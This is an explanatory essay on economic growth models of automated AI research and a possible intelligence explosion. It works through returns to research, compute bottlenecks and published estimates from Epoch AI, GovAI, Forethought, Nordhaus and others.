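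The argument about AI depends less on the historical curve than it may seem to. If the curve is real, it shows that growth once accelerated because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. If Garfinkel is right, that precedent is weak, but an economy able to buy all its labour could still grow much faster. Whether that growth would reach a singularity would then depend on how much harder each new idea is to find, which we cannot learn from Bronze Age population figures.

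## Returns to research when AI does the research

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for how progress depends on the number of researchers and on the difficulty of finding new ideas in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Several recent models of automated AI research start from it. In the formula, technology A improves at a speed of

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

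As in the model by Li and colleagues, λ measures how research output scales with labour, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41%. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles.

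If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of rich economies to the growing number of researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio r. In Kremer's illustration, where 1% population growth sustained 2% growth in technology, r is 2.

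### Software as its own workforce

Suppose AI systems take over all the research, and let A stand for software quality. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute (processing power), C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. New chips and data centres take years to build, so modellers usually hold C fixed. Replacing L with CA gives

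dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power law dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β. When A doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises and the equation has a finite-time singularity. Solomonoff's four-year timetable from 1985 is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

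The letter r has different meanings in different papers. It can mean the returns ratio, λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when r is above 1 under either definition, but the values usually differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.4 and Ord's r is 1.2.

This model avoids the difficult problem of measuring intelligence, because it needs only the cost of running an AI researcher of a given quality. Ord describes the result as an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the model produces more and more AI workers without making them cleverer. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on increasing their intelligence.

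### What the returns ratio leaves open

The returns ratio r determines whether doublings get shorter, but how quickly they shorten also depends on β, since ε = β(r − 1). Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and r is 1.4. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, the singularity comes after about 19 months. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, it comes after about 35 months.

AI progress could also be very fast for a while if r is below 1. GovAI estimates that automation could turn a research workforce of thousands into the equivalent of millions. Suppose it increases the workforce a thousandfold overnight, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, so that r is 0.83. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes about four days. Each later doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, but the first ten still take only two months, compared with almost four years at the old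 pace.

This example would meet GovAI's definition of an intelligence explosion, although its growth is slower than exponential in the long run. It leaves out limits on compute, and a real workforce would grow more gradually. But it shows that an estimate of r below 1 would not rule out a fast takeoff.

### How researchers estimate r

If research inputs and outputs have been growing exponentially, r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. For example, if software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when λ is small. If λ were zero, software would improve at the same speed however many people worked on it, and the true r would be zero. Dividing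 the growth rates would still give a positive number if the number of researchers were growing.

A more careful method is to fit Jones's equation to a series of measurements. The equation has three unknown constants, so this takes at least four measurements of A, and more if the model includes random variation. When data are scarce, researchers can use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. The resulting estimates of λ, β and r depend partly on the starting range. Erdil and colleagues found that they also change substantially with how the modeller represents random variation.

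Deciding what to measure is harder than the statistics. In an example from Erdil and colleagues about chess programs, the input could be the few people who develop the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on software that plays games. In a new field the small group usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so choosing it gives a lower r. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues had this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which compares research effort with results in several industries. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not work out how to count all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs.

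Estimates of output can be just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues compare two sources on China's productivity growth after 1978. One estimate is 3.6% a year and the other is roughly zero, largely because the sources use different GDP figures.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that, for any measure of research input, the data should at least reject the hypothesis that λ is zero. They report that often no available measure meets this standard. In those cases the data cannot show that adding researchers speeds up progress at all, and the estimate of r rests mainly on the modeller's prior beliefs.

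### Estimates for AI software

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured output by how much less compute a system needs to reach the same performance, and input by the number of research papers published in each field.

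The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Of the 90% intervals that GovAI gives, only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. Each year, combined input grew about 3.2-fold and software efficiency tripled, so r is about 0.96.

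The choice of input therefore moves the central estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it. Neither measure is clearly better. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's resources leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic resources have grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r.

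Two papers from the research organisation Forethought extend the argument. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), concludes that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed fixed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), simulates this acceleration. It assumes that better software caused half of recent AI progress and that AI labour is proportional to the level of software. It also models the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

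These papers provide only partly independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden write that both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Ho and Whitfill used the Bayesian method from *Estimating Idea Production*, which Ho co-wrote, and GovAI's figures are averages of Ho and Whitfill's. An error in the shared data or in Jones's equation would affect all of them.

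### GovAI's seventeen months

GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The returns ratio is therefore about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. (Ord's r would also be 1.39 here, but only because β is so close to 1.)

Li and colleagues base their illustration on these values. In it, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. The 4.5 months comes from a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

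The singularity comes after 19 months, so all the growth beyond a factor of 512 happens in about the last seven weeks. GovAI does not expect the model to hold that far and notes that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will reach computational and physical limits.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is a problem. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones included λ because extra researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope their ratio is still reasonably accurate.

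That hope helps with whether there is a singularity, but not with its date, which depends on the difference between λ and β. The table lowers λ while keeping r at GovAI's value and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | ε | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Months until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 | 19 |
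| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 82% | 23 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 91% | 44 | 49 |

With a value of λ that Jones would have accepted, the acceleration takes at least six months longer than GovAI calculates and could easily take more than twice as long.

All these times are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. A doubling time of 4.5 months means software becomes more than six times as efficient each year. If efficiency only triples each year, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their OpenAI estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and GovAI's figure rises from 17 months to 29. But GovAI's calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when a much larger AI workforce takes over.

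### Doubts about the measurements and the model

GovAI gives several reasons why r might differ from these estimates. One is that the estimates measure the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run, which the model requires, depends on the efficiency of inference (running a trained AI model). Better training methods make AI researchers more capable but don't increase their number. To use these figures, GovAI has to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which it calls potentially questionable.

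Nobody knows whether that assumption makes r too high or too low. A million mediocre researchers might never match one genius, so more capable AI could be worth more than the model assumes. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If research output is measured by intelligence, the same inputs have produced less output, so r is lower.

Another difficulty is that AI companies increased their compute enormously during the years the data cover. Some software improvements work well only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Researchers may therefore have credited software with progress that also required more compute. In a takeoff driven by software alone, compute would grow slowly or not at all, so GovAI expects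 this problem to make the estimates of r too high. If research also needs more compute for experiments as it speeds up, the effective r falls further. A simple correction for this by Ho and Whitfill brings all their central estimates below 1.

Most of the estimates also count only software progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later improvements such as better ways for a model to use tools. Including these would raise r.

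Finally, economists have tested Jones's equation only where inputs and outputs grew by a few per cent a year. The AI models apply it to a workforce that grows many times over within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. But researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A value of r that is accurate for today's growth might therefore be far too high for a takeoff.

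### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is unlikely. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate over a long period, and he thinks the claim's defenders, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not given good enough reasons to expect such unusual growth.

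One argument is that good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. In an example from Bloom and colleagues, the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This effect cannot settle the matter on its own, because Jones's equation already includes it. Over those four decades or so, research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, which implies an r of about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, yet r was well above 1. This figure is too high for a loop driven by labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues measured total research spending, which includes equipment. But it shows why Thorstad's conclusion requires evidence that returns diminish faster than the AI workforce grows, not just that they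 diminish.

He also notes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess has risen roughly linearly. If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, exponential growth in hardware or efficiency need not produce even exponential growth in intelligence, let alone a singularity.

This objection works better against the claim that AI will become vastly more intelligent than against the models in this section, which predict a vast number of AI researchers. These models don't require AI to keep getting smarter if more researchers are a good substitute, but it is uncertain whether they are. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. It is also unclear how a straight line on a performance scale translates into productivity.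 Each extra point might add a fixed amount to a researcher's productivity or multiply it by a fixed factor.

Thorstad also argues that growth would run into bottlenecks and physical limits. GovAI agrees that limits exist but disagrees about how far away they are. In GovAI's calculation, progress becomes more than ten times faster during a 512-fold improvement in software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. An improvement of that size therefore has a precedent, although the earlier one took seven years and came while compute was growing rapidly. Thorstad is right that the case for acceleration over many more orders of magnitude is weak, but an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense does not require that.

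### How strong the loop is now

The returns ratio describes what would happen after AI takes over all research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask how strong the feedback loop is today, while people still do much of the work. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

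They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. To find the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is r with compute counted as a research input alongside labour;
- the percentage by which one more ECI point increases research effort;
- the number of ECI points gained from better software.

If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

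Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research with the naive method. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and compute, so the return is 1. To estimate the gain in points, they assume that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. Past models gained about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, or 6.5 per unit of its natural logarithm, and the product uses the second figure. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

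When software quality doubles, AI gains about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same pace. Each point raises research effort by about 15%, so 4.5 points, compounded, are just about enough to double it.

Nobody has measured how much a point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from surveys. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

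At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. A doubling of software quality then increases research effort by nearly 50% instead of 100%. With β at about 1, each doubling of software quality would take roughly 35% longer than the last if staff and compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. GovAI agrees with them that the loop is not yet strong enough.

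However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. If the first eight of those 16 points had added nothing to productivity and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The surveys are not detailed enough to rule this out.

The threshold depends on how fast software is improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list very different estimates of that rate. The table below keeps their other assumptions, including that research inputs triple each year.

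| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9% per point. The result changes at a yearly improvement of about sevenfold, only slightly faster than the starting pace in GovAI's 17-month calculation. So although most of the estimates suggest that the loop is too weak today, the evidence is not strong.

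The calculation is compatible with GovAI's because the two describe different stages of automation. GovAI assumes that, under full automation, doubling software quality doubles research effort. The second and third numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' product then multiply to 1, and their condition becomes r > 1. The two numbers currently multiply to about 0.56, so r would have to exceed about 1.8. As AI takes over more of the work, the required r falls towards 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is 1, so even full automation would leave growth on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

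An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at messier work. Such an acceleration could be brief. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

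Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing number from company accounts. They calculate that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes to running them. At 30% per point, the loop would become self-sustaining once that share passed about half. At 15%, the loop would fall just short of sustaining itself even if AI researchers took up the entire budget.

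No AI company publishes this share. It is probably still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments, but it may not stay small for long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

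## Compute and other inputs that limit the loop

The returns ratio r is a complete test for a singularity only if researchers are the sole input to research. In practice, they also need compute to test their ideas. A larger AI workforce might work around a compute shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at a smaller scale. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test each idea, and that this takes a lot of compute.

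Economists describe the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, companies use about 20% more compute per researcher when σ is 2, but about 5% more when σ is 0.5.

A standard formula for combining the two inputs is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

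where F is research effort, K is compute and L is labour. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL).) The weights of one half are only for illustration. The table holds compute at 1 and shows what happens to research effort as labour grows.

| Labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
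| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, and adding more labour cannot raise it any further. With σ at 2, the same increase raises research effort 266-fold, and there is no upper limit. Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, because the scarce input eventually limits it.

If F replaces L in Jones's formula, a ceiling on research effort removes the singularity, because constant effort cannot sustain even exponential growth while ideas get harder to find.

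But the ceiling can be high. If σ is 0.9, research effort can rise at most 512-fold, and a thousandfold increase in labour raises it about 16-fold. If λ is also 1, a company that suddenly acquired that much AI labour would make a year's progress in about three weeks. Progress would then slow, and there would be no t*. So a σ below 1 rules out a singularity in this model, but not an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense.

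### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output requires many tasks. Machines do the automated ones, people do the rest, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another.

If σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do hold growth back, an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. As machines make some tasks very cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that have not improved, and those tasks come to determine overall growth.

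The ceiling depends on h, the share of tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited machines, output cannot exceed 1/h^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would produce without machines. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times that output when people do half the tasks, 100 times when they do 10%, and 10,000 times when they do 1%.

Automation can therefore continue forever without growth accelerating. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 11% a year, and if investment keeps up, output settles into exponential growth at that rate.

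Aghion, Jones and Jones also described two ways in which growth could escape this limit. In one, growth is double-exponential, like that of dA/dt = A log A, so the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the tasks in production and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. For example, suppose each £1 of machines produces 25p of output a year and people reinvest a fifth of it, so the stock of machines grows by 5% a year. If technology improves by 2% a year, the output of each machine doubles in about 35 years, and the stock of machines then grows by 10% a year. After another 35 years, it grows by 20% a year.

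In the other, output becomes infinite in finite time, because machines also speed up the improvement of technology. Take the case where σ is 1 and the number of people is fixed. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, and b the share of research tasks. As with population in Kremer's model, the stock of machines adjusts to what technology can support, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises it by 1/(1−a)%. The extra machines speed up research by b/(1−a)%, while the greater difficulty of new ideas slows it by β%. There is a singularity if

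b/(1−a) > β.

Partial automation can be enough here. With β at 1, it is enough for machines to do 60% of the tasks in both production and research, since 0.6/0.4 is 1.5, but 40% is too little, since 0.4/0.6 is about 0.67.

However, this result holds only if σ is at least 1. If σ is even slightly lower, any fixed share of tasks done by humans eventually stops the acceleration, whether that share is 40% or 1%. A singularity then requires either full automation or a human share that shrinks quickly enough as technology improves.

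### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of such an acceleration in American economic data. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. If σ between them is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates. If σ is below 1, he concluded, rapid progress in information technology will eventually make no difference to the economy.

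In one of Nordhaus's simulations, labour is constant, information capital becomes 10% more productive each year and σ is 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages rise by 200% in year 80 alone, although workers receive a shrinking share of income. This is the milder of the two explosions that Aghion, Jones and Jones described, because the productivity of capital improves at a fixed rate, so what Nordhaus calls the Singularity has no t*.

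He derived six predictions from the model. The table gives his results for the United States. The three results on the amount of capital, information capital and wages are taken from a summary in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | No. It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend |
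| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | No. The rate of decline was steady or slowing |
| Capital grows quickly relative to output | No. It was slowly falling relative to output |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would take over 100 years to dominate |
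| Wage growth accelerates | No. It was slowing |

The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected. Even the favourable results suggest a long wait, because the acceleration in the simulation becomes obvious once capital receives about 80% of income, and at the recent pace the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving goods, which could raise growth without any change in production. Overall, they were shifting slightly away from those goods, which reduced consumption growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year.

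The tests show that the American economy was not accelerating by 2014. They are weaker evidence about the future, because an acceleration is hard to see in its early stages. Nordhaus calculates that if computers make up 2% of consumption, get 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods and have a σ of 1.25, their share rises to only 2.6% in a decade, which is close to what happened. A commentator in the forum discussion objected that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

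They also measure the wrong thing for a takeoff that begins inside AI companies. Software research could accelerate for some time before it affected national productivity or wages, so estimating σ for AI research itself is more direct.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both labour and compute into Jones's formula. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can and that the stock of chips is fixed. The condition for explosive software growth then depends on σ. In the table, γ is the weight of compute in research, which was one half in the first example.

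| σ | Condition for an explosion | Equivalent condition on r |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | None: ideas must get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| Above 1 | λ > β | r > 1 |

When σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for compute, and the usual condition on r applies again. When σ is exactly 1, labour still helps without limit, but only in proportion to its weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their estimate for OpenAI, r has to exceed 3, well above all their central estimates.

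When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because under it a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response, and got a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can readily replace compute.

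They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because a realistic experiment may need more compute as AI models grow. A company that increases both its research compute and the size of its training runs a hundredfold can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

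The two measures lead to opposite results because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose relative to salaries. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When the model uses the price of compute, companies appear to have switched to it from labour as it got cheaper. When the model uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew so quickly, companies spent more even as the price increased, so they probably couldn't replace experiments with labour.

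Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data | σ, using total compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014 to 2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With adjusted compute prices, in the first column, the estimate of σ falls below 1, where the model has no singularity unless ideas get easier to find. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which understates this difference. Neither this estimate nor the one from 2020 onwards is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

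The second column has a worse problem, even though it looks more consistent. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

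The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also cover a period when people did nearly all the research. Even a precise estimate of σ for that period might not hold if labour became a thousand times more abundant relative to compute.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a frontier model from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if better AI researchers could learn from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments would grow along with the software, even on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu propose running controlled experiments to measure σ directly.

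### Several research sectors at once

A shortage of compute matters less if AI also helps produce more of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one research sector can speed up progress in others. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Better technology also raises economic output, which can pay for more research and so creates another feedback loop.

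Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. Suppose a 1% improvement in all technologies speeds up research by 0.6% through better tools and more AI labour, and by another 0.5% through higher spending. If the same improvement also makes new ideas harder to find, slowing research by 1%, neither loop is enough alone, but their combined 1.1% makes the growth rate rise.

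Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years.

An example with two sectors, software and chips, shows how even 5% can matter. Suppose software research has an r of 0.9 and AI does all of it. Each doubling of AI labour then supports only 0.9 of a doubling in software, so progress slows. Suppose also that the same AI systems do 5% of chip research, which has an r of 5, the figure implied by the history of chip density. If σ is 1, doubling AI labour also supports 5% × 5 = 0.25 of a doubling in chips. The amount of AI labour depends on software and chips together, so each doubling supports 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 further doublings, and growth is singular.

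The next table changes one number in this example at a time. A result above 1 means singular growth.

| Assumptions | Doublings of AI labour that each doubling supports |
|---|---|
| The original example | 1.15 |
| AI does no chip research | 0.90 |
| AI does 80% of software research instead of all of it | 0.97 |
| r for chips is 2 instead of 5 | 1.00 |
| r for software is 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.95 |

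The small contribution from chips matters only because software is already close to the threshold. The result depends mostly on the assumption that AI has fully automated software research. If AI did only half of that research, r for software would have to exceed 1.5.

The value of σ matters even more. In a sector where AI does 5% of the tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles research effort if σ is 1, and a further increase would raise it again. If σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can raise research effort there by more than 11%, because people still have to do the other 95% of the tasks. The 0.25 in the example then shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, and the loop again depends on software alone.

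Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. So when tasks cannot easily replace one another, 5% automation is enough only as a starting point. AI must keep taking over more of the other sectors' work, at a rate that no one has yet observed outside software.

The six-year figure also depends on the pace of AI progress used to calibrate the simulation and on the assumption of full automation of software research, which AI companies have not yet achieved. So the simulation is better evidence that loops can reinforce one another than evidence for any particular date.

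Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* had earlier estimated a chance of roughly 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the loop that produces more chips. These odds are not independent support for the simulation, because the essay draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the simulation's authors. Still, the ranking suggests that the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are the ones that involve building things, which takes longer than changing software.

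### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a condition for how fast automation would have to advance in software research. Tadepalli rejects the assumption in Jones's formula that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, instead divides research into tasks, as Aghion, Jones and Jones did with production. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

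Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 900 AI researchers. However capable the AI becomes, the company can't get more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work, ten times what the humans do alone, unless the AI also becomes more efficient. A more capable AI can do more kinds of task, but the same compute is then divided among more of them.

Tasks left for people also limit the loop, even if efficiency improves. Tadepalli takes the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to be 0.61. With that value, even an unlimited AI workforce can't raise research effort above about six times the human total if people must do half of the tasks, or about 370 times if they must do 10%.

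An explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. Each has its own returns ratio:

- The efficiency ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.
- The capability ratio is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of research effort.

If both ratios are above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity, and if either is below 1, growth eventually slows. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the singularity is still possible because the human share can shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit.

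Tadepalli combined four published estimates and estimated that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio is 1.07. Lowering it by about 6% would bring it to the threshold.

Tadepalli measured capability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the horizon for 50% success has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not do before. The capability ratio is 3.45, and it would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero, the least favourable value.

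This calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also assumes that the 96 tasks in METR's tests have the same spread of lengths as real AI research, which includes projects much longer than any of them. If long projects make up a larger share of research than this sample suggests, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work.

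Both ratios are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew values at random from plausible ranges for all the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right.

He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. His four estimates of its progress range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, to 3.2-fold a year, for the falling cost of running a model at a fixed test score. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give an efficiency ratio of 0.1 and the highest 1.36. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress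 produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out some routes to faster progress. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at that task. The model also cannot describe what would happen if AI took over research completely.

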